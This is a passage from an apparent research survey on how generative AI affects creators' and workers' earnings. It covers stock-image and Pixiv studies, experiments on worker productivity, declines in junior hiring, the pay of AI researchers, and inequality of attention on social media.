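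Chakrabarty and colleagues report average revenue per book, which does not show whether bestsellers or ordinary books earned less. Suppose one of 100 novels earns $50,000 and the others earn $500 each. The average falls by about a fifth if the bestseller loses 40% of its revenue, or if each of the other 99 does. Only the second case would widen the gap between the bestseller and the rest. Median revenue, or revenue at fixed ranks, would help distinguish the two cases.

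Individual reports are also inconclusive. Holloway writes in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books* that the self-published author Jess Michaels has seen a steep drop in sales since ChatGPT improved, but sales can fall for many reasons.

Traditional publishers may gain if readers come to see a publisher's name as a sign that a person wrote the book. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* after allegations that its author had used AI, which she denied. Readers have no such assurance when they buy a self-published novel on Amazon, so human authors without a publisher or an established audience may find it harder to stand out.

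## Stock images and online illustration

Economists have studied the arrival of AI images on a large stock-image site and on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share anime and manga drawings. On both sites, people who did not use AI produced less and lost buyers or viewers. Newcomers who used AI seem to have caused most of these losses, rather than a few stars pulling further ahead.

### How a stock-image site pays

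A stock-image site sells ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. A journalist writing about petrol prices might buy a photograph of a woman filling up her car. Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest sites, which offers almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and contributors receive 33% of the net price of each one. If a $30 plan covers ten pictures, each picture a buyer uses earns its contributor about $1.

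Every picture sells for the same price, so unlike a star in Rosen's model, a contributor cannot charge more for better work and can earn more only by selling more. Selling the same picture many times is hard because buyers prefer images that nobody has used before. In the sample, 73% of images had never sold, and most of the others had probably sold only once. Income therefore depends on supplying many different pictures that someone wants, and generative AI makes supplying them much cheaper.

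### Comparing markets with and without AI images

In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Contributors had to label these images and risked losing their accounts if they lied. Because of copyright concerns, the site continued to ban AI from editorial images, which include pictures of real brands, such as a Starbucks café.

The ban let Goldberg and Lam use a difference-in-differences comparison, the method Koenig applied to television. Suppose contributors upload 40 images a month to each kind of market before the change. Afterwards they upload 80 a month where the site accepts AI images and 50 where it does not. Uploads double where AI images are accepted, but the 25% growth in the other markets suggests that they would probably have grown by 25% anyway. Dividing 2 by 1.25 gives 1.6, so accepting AI images raises uploads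 by 60%. This estimate is right only if both kinds of market would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a separate market, and 395 of the keywords were brands. Their regression has roughly this form:

log(Y + 1) = market effect + month effect + β × (1 if the market accepts AI images)

Y is the number of new images, active sellers or sales in a month. The market effects remove lasting differences between keywords, and the month effects remove site-wide changes. The percentage change is e^β − 1. The paper's introduction reports rises of 78% in new images and 39% in sales, but these are the values of β, which convert to rises of 119% and 48%.

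Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives revised estimates from the same study.

| Monthly outcome | 2025 version, converted | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers of non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

Both versions show that sales of non-AI images fell by about 30%. The growth in total sales is much less certain. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed each sale took place in the month the image was uploaded. When they spread sales over later months instead, total sales rose by only 13% and non-AI sales fell by 34%.

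The two versions also differ on the average seller. Sales per active seller fell by about 22% in the 2025 version, because the number of sellers grew faster than sales, but rose by about 24% in the 2026 version. For people who sold non-AI images, average sales fell by 12% in the 2025 version and barely changed in the 2026 version. These are rough calculations from average effects across keywords. A stable average could also hide losses, since the quality of non-AI images rose, which suggests that weaker sellers had left.

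Brand markets are an imperfect comparison group. Before the change, 82% of new images in those markets sold, compared with 24% in the others, although activity in the two groups had followed similar trends. The number of non-AI sellers also fell by about 16% in the six months after the announcement, before the policy took effect. Some contributors may have left in protest or because they expected lower sales.

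Customers may also have begun making their own pictures with tools such as Midjourney. That would have reduced demand for ordinary stock images more than for pictures of real brands, and the comparison would make that loss look like an effect of the site's policy. Goldberg and Lam think this is less likely, because customers pay the site partly for clear legal rights.

### Niche subjects and pictures of people

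Goldberg and Lam split the keywords at the median size of 374 images, and also separated those that mainly bring up pictures of people.

| Change after the policy | Smaller markets | Larger markets | Pictures of people | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +163% | +85% | +145% | +87% |
| New non-AI images | −13% | −25% | −17% | −23% |
| Active sellers of non-AI images | −18% | −25% | −20% | −24% |
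| Sales of non-AI images | −23% | −38% | −32% | −31% |

According to Goldberg and Lam, niche markets are particularly at risk because production there became almost entirely AI-generated. But production and sales of non-AI images fell more in larger markets. This is possible because a few hundred AI images can dominate a subject that had few pictures to begin with, even if most of its photographers stay. The share of new non-AI images that sold did fall more in smaller markets, by about seven percentage points compared with four in larger ones.

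Sellers offered many AI images of people, but non-AI sellers were less likely to leave this category than other categories. The site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture. A photographer can get one from a model, but an AI-generated face may resemble a real person who never agreed to appear. The rule may help photographers compete, but it does not seem to have protected their sales, which fell about as much as sales of pictures of other subjects.

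### Did a few sellers take over?

Goldberg and Lam measured how concentrated sales were with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of sellers' percentage shares. A single seller gives an index of 10,000. The average keyword had an index of about 1,200, roughly what eight equal sellers would give. The AI policy had no clear effect on the index, so the sales of AI images must have gone to many newcomers.

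Among non-AI images alone, the index rose by 539 points from an average of about 1,400, which is like going from seven equal sellers to five. The index can rise this much without any seller pulling ahead of the others. If three of ten equal sellers leave and the other seven stay equal, it goes from 1,000 to 1,429, a similar proportional increase. But the index would hardly change if only tiny sellers left, so Goldberg and Lam conclude that some of those who left had significant sales.

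The study therefore provides clearer evidence that AI users are replacing other sellers than that income is becoming more concentrated. However, an index calculated for each keyword could miss a company that uses AI to supply images for thousands of keywords. Such a company might have a small share of each keyword and still earn far more than anyone else on the site.

### Human illustrators on Pixiv

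Pictures on Pixiv are free to view. Artists use the site to build an audience, then earn money from subscriptions, commissions and printed books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses data on more than ten million posts to study how these artists responded to the NovelAI image generator, which the American company Anlatan launched in October 2022. NovelAI produces anime-style pictures for as little as $10 a month. The month after its launch, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics.

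AI spread less in comics because NovelAI drew the same character slightly differently each time. This does not matter in a single illustration, but readers notice if a character's clothes change between panels. Kim and colleagues could therefore use comic artists as a comparison group.

Illustrators posted about 10% less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. The shortfall was about 14% among commercial illustrators, meaning those who regularly linked to sites where fans could pay them. Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators switched to posting mainly AI images. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted nearly 90% of the AI content. Newcomers who used AI posted about 15 illustrations a month, while established illustrators posted 1.6.

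Kim and colleagues measured attention by counting bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like. Bookmarks per illustration fell 28% to 32% relative to comics. Much of this could be because viewers' bookmarks were spread over more pictures. If AI images made up 22% of illustrations and drew as many bookmarks each as the others, and the total number of bookmarks stayed the same, each picture would get 22% fewer. Some viewers may also have switched from illustrations to comics, which would exaggerate the estimated loss by raising bookmarks in the comparison group.

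The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month, cut back most, by about 15%. The least prolific half posted about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped some of them with sketches or details. Output became more equal. But these groups are based on output rather than popularity, so they don't show whether attention also became more equal.

### How illustrators responded to AI competition

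Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art based on a franchise such as Pokémon. For each major franchise, Kim and colleagues measured exposure to AI as

AI illustrations per month after the launch / illustrations per month before it

Only AI illustrations by newcomers counted toward a franchise's exposure. If artists had posted 1,000 Pokémon pictures a month and newcomers then added 100 AI pictures a month, Pokémon's exposure would be 0.1. The video game *Genshin Impact* was among the most exposed franchises.

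Human illustrators lost more attention in franchises with greater exposure. The estimates imply that raising exposure from 0 to 0.5 would reduce bookmarks per picture by about 45% and the number of posts by about 7%, though the drop in posts could be due to chance. AI users chose which franchises to draw, so other differences between the franchises may explain part of both results.

Each illustrator's exposure was the average across the pictures they had posted before the launch. The most exposed 15% began to draw a wider range of subjects. Compared with other illustrators, they added an average of 0.06 franchises a month, or one extra franchise for about one illustrator in 17. By a second measure, based on descriptive tags such as "black hair", the most exposed illustrators reduced the share of their tags that were popular with AI users from about 20% to 18%.

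These changes are small, but Pixiv's data cover only the first six months after the launch. Goldberg also finds that sellers of non-AI stock images moved into niches, while AI images clustered around similar content.

### Payments for training data

Some of the people losing sales to AI images made work that was used to train the image generators. Goldberg and Lam cite an estimate that Midjourney trained its model on more than 100 million images without their owners' consent. According to Kim and colleagues, creators are rarely paid for training data because AI companies keep most details of the data confidential and the law is unsettled.

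Stock archives are especially useful for training AI because titles and tags describe what each picture shows. Wolff (2025), in *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*, focuses on this kind of information when analyzing the value of the image-licensing market. The company that runs an archive can sell access to all of it at once, whereas an individual photographer has little to offer an AI company that needs millions of pictures.

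Even a large licensing deal might bring most contributors very little. Shutterstock, one of the biggest stock-image companies, put its library at 450 million photos and videos, according to RedShark News' *Getty Images scraps 3.7bn Shutterstock merger after UK ruling*. Suppose a company licensed a library of that size for $100 million, divided 33% of the money equally among the files, and kept the other $67 million. Each file would earn about seven cents, so a photographer with 1,000 files would receive about $73.

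How the company divides the money would also affect who gains. Equal payments per file favour contributors with large catalogues, including those whose pictures nobody buys. Payments based on past sales would favour contributors who already earn the most and leave out everyone whose pictures have never sold.

Training AI on people's work can also discourage them from contributing. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peukert and others, in which photographers uploaded fewer pictures when a site used their work for AI training. The site's editors had selected these photographers' work, and they may have reacted more strongly than typical contributors would.

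### The abandoned merger of Getty and Shutterstock

Competition from AI also influenced a decision about how concentrated the stock-image business could become. In January 2025 Getty Images agreed to buy its rival Shutterstock in a deal worth $3.7 billion (Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*). The US Department of Justice approved the deal without conditions in February 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Britain's competition regulator objected to part of it.

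The CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026) treated editorial images, which include news, sport and celebrity pictures, as a separate market from ordinary stock images. The merged company would have supplied about half or more of Britain's editorial images. The regulator found few good alternatives and high barriers for new suppliers. AI companies cannot generate genuine photographs of real events such as football matches. The CMA therefore allowed the merger only if Shutterstock sold its whole editorial business.

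The CMA concluded that Adobe, Canva and AI companies would provide enough competition in ordinary stock images. A quarter of the customers it surveyed expected to use generative AI considerably more over the next two years. The CMA had earlier been concerned about stock images, but AI continued to improve during the investigation, according to its *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026).

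Getty called off the merger anyway, and the CMA cancelled its inquiry on 7 July 2026. The regulator called Getty's decision a commercial choice and said the search for a buyer for Shutterstock's editorial business was well advanced. Shutterstock's shares fell about 30% in after-hours trading when the news broke, according to RedShark News.

AI has made it harder for stock-image companies to dominate their market, but photographers do not necessarily benefit. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, has been much more widely adopted than the AI tools from Getty and Shutterstock. Many Getty and Shutterstock customers already use Adobe's design software, which also gives access to stock images. That software is a complementary asset that could let Adobe take a larger share of spending on images even as more people supply them.

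### Why images may differ from songs and books

Stock-image buyers rarely care how famous the seller is. Goldberg and Lam suggest that prices may be uniform because a picture's value depends more on how well it matches a buyer's needs than on its general quality. A stock picture also becomes less useful once others have used it, whereas a song can become more attractive as more people hear it. Although any number of buyers could download the same file, most want different pictures. The market therefore had few star sellers whose advantage AI could increase.

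Some advantage may still build up over time. Goldberg and Lam cite anecdotal evidence that the site's search results favour contributors who have sold well. If so, someone who used AI to make many early sales could become easier to find under other keywords too.

Illustrators on Pixiv are more like musicians and novelists, because fans can follow a particular artist and pay for a monthly subscription. A loyal audience may protect an artist's income even when casual viewers spend more time on AI images. But commercial illustrators, who had the most to gain from such an audience, reduced their posting more than other illustrators did. Pixiv's data on posts and bookmarks don't show whether their incomes fell or they kept more of their work for paying subscribers.

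## Knowledge work: do weaker or stronger workers gain more?

In most experiments, AI improves the work of weaker workers more than that of stronger ones. But companies that adopted AI cut back on junior hiring while their senior workforce kept growing. Neither finding shows what happened to the highest earners, because most of the data omits their bonuses, shares and profits.

### Experiments with writers, support agents and consultants

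In one of the first experiments, published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to ChatGPT raised the quality of the writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time it took by about 0.83 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely results vary. If results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the average. People who had written worse without AI gained more from it.

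Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and novice or less skilled agents resolved 30–34% more. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* reports that the most experienced agents became only slightly faster and that the quality of their work fell a little. If a novice resolves two issues an hour and an expert three, the expert leads by 50%. A 30% improvement for the novice alone would cut that lead to 15%.

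The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. This made those agents' know-how less scarce, although they gained little from the assistant themselves.

Consultants and programmers showed a similar pattern. Among 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved work quality by about 43% for those who started in the lower half and 17% for those in the upper half. In three experiments with 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers.

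AI can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers partly by hindering the stronger ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI can disrupt the way the best agents work.

### A test across education levels

These experiments compared people in the same occupation, whom employers had already selected for similar abilities. To study a wider range of abilities, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45 and divided them by education. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree, if they had started one.

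Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a short report with a chart and a table, explain what had gone wrong and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, got an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
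|---|---|---|---|
| Task without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Gain from AI | 1.242 | 0.834 | |

The scores are in standard deviations, measured from the average of the less educated group without AI. AI closed about three quarters of the gap between the less and more educated groups. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it, so in this task access to AI mattered more than education.

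The gap between more and less educated people partly returned when they could no longer use AI. On the follow-up questions, less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not, but 0.200 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had also used it. Employers who need people to work without a chatbot, such as in meetings, would still have some reason to prefer the more educated.

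Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13% of participants without access used AI anyway, which would make the measured gains too small. Another AI model graded the answers, and it might have favoured AI-written text. As a check, two economics students graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and their marks closely matched the model's.

### Where stronger workers gained more

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of this kind. AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in seven of them, which covered advertising, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gap in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

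The entrepreneurs were small business owners in Kenya who received advice from an AI assistant. On average their revenues and profits did not change significantly, but owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Running a business is less well defined than answering a customer's question. The owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to ignore, and someone with poor judgement may follow bad advice they would not have thought of alone.

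Evidence on programmers is divided. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), whose results Cruces and colleagues summarise, used data on more than 160,000 developers and found that productivity gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of a benefit for those early in their careers. The experiments with 4,867 developers found the opposite. Random assignment makes the experiments better evidence of cause, but their count of completed tasks may miss time later spent fixing AI-written code. Experienced programmers are probably better at spotting errors in that code.

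The legal and consulting experiments tested chatbots that help with a set task. AI agents can carry out a series of steps with little supervision, and the same people may not gain most from them.

### When AI takes over one part of a job

Benzell and Myers explain the mixed results with a model in which a job consists of two tasks. In the simplest version, a worker's output is

Y = √(L₁ × L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the worker's skills at the two tasks. A worker hands a task to AI only if the AI is better at it.

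Suppose two analysts analyse data and then advise a client. The weaker one has a skill of 1 in analysis and 4 in advice, and the stronger one has 4 and 9. The table shows what happens as AI gets better at analysis while people still give all the advice.

| AI's skill at analysis | Weaker analyst's output | Stronger analyst's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
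| 2.25 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |

At first only the weaker analyst uses the AI, so the gap in output shrinks. Once the AI's skill passes 4, both use it. The stronger analyst is better at advice, and better analysis makes good advice more valuable, so the gap grows again. The gap could therefore narrow in an experiment with an early AI model and widen in a repeat with a later one.

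Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output. The ratio does not rise again in this example, because the stronger analyst produces 60% of the two analysts' combined output whether the AI's skill is 4 or 25. If pay were proportional to output, the stronger analyst's share of income would not grow.

A more general version of the formula allows the ratio to rise in jobs where one weak part spoils the whole. In the extreme case, output equals the lower of the two skills. The stronger analyst then starts with four times the weaker one's output. Their outputs are equal when the AI's skill is 4, but when it reaches 9 the stronger analyst produces 2.25 times as much, because advice skill now limits the weaker one's output.

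All this assumes that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Suppose instead that the stronger analyst has a skill of 16 in analysis but only 1 in advice, while the weaker one has 1 in analysis and 4 in advice. The stronger analyst produces 4 and the weaker one 2. An AI with a skill of 4 in advice would double the stronger analyst's output to 8 and leave the weaker one's at 2. If the AI had a skill of 16 in analysis instead, the weaker analyst would overtake the stronger, 8 to 4.

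Across the economy, workers who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the maths and verbal SAT scores of 1,618 American workers. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined, though only about 0.3 to 0.5 in legal services. This fits the many experiments in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers, if the AI was better than the weakest workers but not the best.

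The pattern may reverse within one company. An employer that hires people of about the same overall ability will end up with some who are better at analysis and others who are better at advice. If so, results from a single company are a poor guide to the whole economy.

### Why better work may not bring better pay

The participants in Argentina could earn up to 25,000 pesos, about $18. For fairness, Cruces and colleagues ranked each person only against others with the same education and the same access to AI, then paid the full amount to the top third, half to the middle third and nothing to the bottom third. Every group therefore earned the same on average, no matter how much AI had improved its work. Employers who pay people by how they rank against their colleagues could produce a similar result without intending to.

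In ordinary jobs, juniors and seniors also do different work. In Lichtinger's example of a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos, while a partner manages clients and plans legal strategy. If researchers ask both to write a memo, they may find that AI helps the associate more. But the firm may decide that it needs fewer associates, because the partner can have AI draft the memo. The experiment can't show this effect, because the researchers decided in advance that a person would do the task.

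Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model companies in which less knowledgeable workers solve routine problems and pass the difficult ones to experts. In their model, AI that can only give advice mainly benefits the less knowledgeable, who then depend less on experts. AI that can work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, because it competes with routine workers and gives experts more work to supervise. The assistants in the experiments were closer to the first kind, and AI agents are closer to the second.

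Even workers who keep their jobs may not receive the value of their improvement. Suppose a consulting firm sells one consultant's reports for $5,000 each and a better consultant's for $8,000. It pays the weaker consultant $3,000 per report, which is what they could earn elsewhere, and the stronger one $6,000 because their reports sell for $3,000 more. AI then raises the value of the weaker consultant's reports to $9,000 and the stronger one's to $10,000.

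| Per pair of reports | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clients pay | $13,000 | $19,000 |
| Weaker consultant | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Stronger consultant | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Left for the firm | $4,000 | $12,000 |

The consultants' pay is more equal, but the firm keeps three times as much as before. It can do so only because it has a complementary asset, such as a trusted name or a list of clients. If clients could get equally good reports from many other firms, or from a chatbot, competition would push the price down and the clients would gain instead.

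Chen and Meng described this effect in a theoretical paper on AI and complementary assets. They have since replaced the paper with an empirical study of young workers' employment, so the theory is best treated as a hypothesis.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, by Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt, predicts that AI will narrow wage inequality and raise average wages. In its model, workers can change occupations and learn new skills as AI assists with tasks, takes them over or makes them simpler. Lichtinger's work with Hosseini predicts larger productivity gains in occupations that need more expertise, which widens wage gaps, but also easier entry into those occupations, which narrows them. Both models are about wages, and company owners could still take a larger share of income.

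### Fewer junior hires

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examines what happened to junior jobs, using the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American companies. It counts a company as an AI adopter if the company had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so. They made up 3.7% of the sample but employed about 16% of its workers.

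Junior employment followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022 at companies that adopted generative AI and at those that didn't. It then fell about 9% at adopters relative to the other companies over six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters and continued to.

The companies that adopted AI mostly hired fewer juniors and did not push out the ones they had. Their juniors became less likely to leave. AI-exposed tasks also disappeared from these companies' advertisements for junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable sign that AI helped juniors take over some senior work, which would have made them more useful to employers.

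Adopters were larger than other companies and differed in other ways. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether higher interest rates could have hit adopters' junior staff harder, and found no evidence of it. They also found that the decline began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. Companies may have stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do later. If they overestimated the technology, some of the jobs could come back.

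Swedish evidence is similar. ProMarket reports that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 fell sharply at employers with high exposure to AI, while layoffs and resignations changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, which makes it harder to dismiss established workers.

### The 19% gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work, and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest.

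Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. The losses for young people were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. But the payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid occupations, so the highest earners could have gained a great deal without any change in these figures.

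Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimate from 18 percentage points to 9. It isn't clear which estimate is more accurate. If graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller one is closer to AI's effect. But AI may threaten these jobs precisely because it can do what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

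The payroll sample also over-represents large companies. It showed a gap of 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024. In a national survey, the gap over the same period was only about 2 points and could have been zero.

### Was it AI?

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, provide the comparison that is hardest to reconcile with blaming AI for job losses among young workers. They ranked industries by exposure to generative AI and examined how young workers in the same industries fared after earlier recessions. For each period, they calculated how much employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell in exposed industries compared with other industries, then subtracted the same difference for people aged 35 to 44.

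| Period | Young workers' relative loss in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | 15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 18% |
| 2023–2025 | 16% |

Young people in these industries had fallen behind by about as much twice before generative AI existed. Employers trying to save money may simply find it easiest to stop hiring beginners for office jobs. However, the United States was not in a recession from 2023 to 2025. In periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not start or end in a recession, the same measure usually ranged from a loss of 8% to a gain of 9%, so the recent fall is unusual for a growing economy.

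Using a separate household survey, Meng and Chen estimated a relative loss of about 12% from mid-2025 to September 2026. The estimate shrank to about 2%, and the loss could have been zero, when they used a method that gives more weight to small groups of workers. In that survey, the number of young people in exposed occupations did not fall, but it failed to grow as it did elsewhere.

Remote work is another possible cause, since new staff are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method as closely as they could to payroll data and still found the link. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

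Hosseini and Lichtinger's results are harder to explain by a weak graduate job market, because their study compares juniors with seniors at the same company and allows for separate trends in each industry. AI probably accounts for part of the fall in junior hiring, but the 19% gap is too high an estimate of its effect.

### Freelancers

Freelancers sell individual jobs, so a client can replace them with AI without dismissing anyone. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the online marketplace Upwork after the release of ChatGPT. Freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than if they had followed the same trend as other freelancers.

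Freelancers with better past performance lost at least as much as the rest, and there were signs that the best lost more. Skill compression would produce this pattern, since it gives clients less reason to pay extra for the best writers.

The study measured the short-term effects of early AI models, so it may not describe the market in 2026. But it suggests that experience may protect freelancers less than it protects senior employees. Senior employees also know their company, clients and colleagues, while a client on Upwork buys little more than the finished text.

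### Fewer beginners and the share of the top

A fall in junior hiring widens the gap between age groups, but it doesn't necessarily make the highest earners richer. Suppose a firm has ten juniors who earn $60,000 each, five seniors who earn $150,000 each and one partner who earns $1 million. The partner receives 43% of the total. If the firm hires two fewer juniors and everyone else's pay stays the same, the partner's share rises to 45%, but the partner still earns $1 million.

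| | Ten juniors | Eight juniors, clients get the savings | Eight juniors, partner gets the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's income | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Partner's share | 43% | 45% | 48% |
| Average income | $147,000 | $159,000 | $168,000 |

In the middle column, nobody at the firm earns more, but the partner's share and the average both rise because the firm has two fewer low earners. The middle and last columns differ in whether income has moved to the top, and data on junior headcounts are not enough to tell them apart.

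An age gap can also be temporary, unlike a gap between rich and poor families, because junior workers can become senior ones. If graduates start their careers a year or two late and then catch up, their lifetime incomes may change little. But early earnings strongly influence later ones, and people who never get a first job in a field cannot become senior in it. If fewer people become senior, those who do could command higher pay, unless AI can also do their work by then.

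Among juniors, Hosseini and Lichtinger found the largest relative declines for graduates of middle-ranking universities, and smaller ones for graduates of the most and least prestigious. A degree from a famous university may be a complementary asset for someone with no track record. Graduates of the least prestigious universities may have lost less because they were cheaper to employ.

### What leading AI researchers earn

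The clearest case of very high pay in knowledge work is that of people who build AI. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000 a year, many researchers at leading AI companies earn millions, and the most sought-after earn over $30 million. These figures are rough, and the highest come from news reports.

Rosen's theory can explain the top researchers' pay without assuming that they are hundreds of times better than others. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a few models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once.

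A larger budget also makes the same difference in ability worth more. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing. One researcher's choice of experiments makes that computing 1% more useful, and another's makes it 1.3% more useful. The second researcher is worth $30 million a year more to the company. In a university laboratory that spends $1 million a year on computing, the same difference in ability is worth $3,000.

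The company also cannot replace the better researcher with several good ones. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory with enough computing power for ten large experiments. A very good researcher can learn something useful from two of them, and a star researcher can learn from three. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they all learn from the same two experiments.

Some of the pay may have nothing to do with research ability. Leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies have not run, and many of them manage teams. AI companies also believe they are racing for an enormous prize, so they may pay more for a slightly better chance of winning than the work is worth to anyone else. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta offered $100 million packages to researchers at OpenAI.

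Nobody has a good measure of how much better one AI researcher is than another, so it is hard to tell how much of the pay gap reflects ability. Companies have the same problem when they hire, so they may pay for a well-known name or a successful past project. That is closer to MacDonald's theory of early success than to Rosen's theory of talent.

The leading firms are also receiving a growing share of the AI specialists who change jobs, according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). Pay can stay high as long as several rich companies compete for the same people. If only one or two were left, they would have less reason to raise their offers.

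Very few knowledge workers produce something that a billion people use. Epoch AI compares earnings at the 90th percentile with the median in the same occupation. The ratio is 4.2 for actors and 1.4 for truck drivers, who can each drive only one truck at a time. Lawyers and consultants have been closer to truck drivers in how many people each can serve.

AI agents could change that. Epoch AI expects researchers with good judgement and management experience to gain most as their work shifts towards supervising large numbers of agents. A leading lawyer who supervised agents in the same way might take on many more clients, taking work from the lawyers those clients would otherwise have hired. The size of this effect depends on how much checking the work still needs, because a lawyer who must read every page before signing it cannot serve many more clients.

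## Who gets recommended, cited and read

As the number of works grows, people depend more on recommendation systems, search engines and chatbots to select among them. Attention on social media was already very unequal, and small publishers have recently lost far more of their search traffic than large ones. But AI search also leads some readers to less popular topics and smaller websites, so it does not always favour the already well known.

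### Attention on social media

Strauss and colleagues compared six groups of creators, using Patreon earnings as a measure of attention. Their data cover March of 2018, 2021 and 2024 and more than 100,000 creators who earned over $10 a month. They kept only creators who linked to one social media platform or none, so the earnings of someone who linked only to YouTube mostly reflect attention there.

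The table shows the 2024 results after subtracting 1 from each exponent to match Gabaix's formula. A lower number means more inequality.

| Where creators find their audience | Pareto exponent | How much rarer creators are who earn ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.80 | 6 times |
| Instagram | 0.84 | 7 times |
| Twitch | 0.93 | 9 times |
| Facebook | 0.94 | 9 times |
| Patreon only | 1.24 | 17 times |
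| Twitter | 1.35 | 22 times |

Strauss and colleagues suggest that recommendation algorithms explain the difference. YouTube and Instagram choose much of what people see, whereas Twitter relied for longer on whom its users followed. In their model, a share γ of new attention goes to creators at random, and the rest goes to creators in proportion to the attention they already have. The exponent is then

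ζ = 1 / (1 − γ)

The exponent is 1.33, close to Twitter's, if a quarter of new attention is random, and 1 if none is. The model cannot produce an exponent below 1, so it does not explain the four most unequal platforms. Popular creators on those platforms may gain new attention more than in proportion to the attention they already have, or something other than the algorithm may be adding to the inequality.

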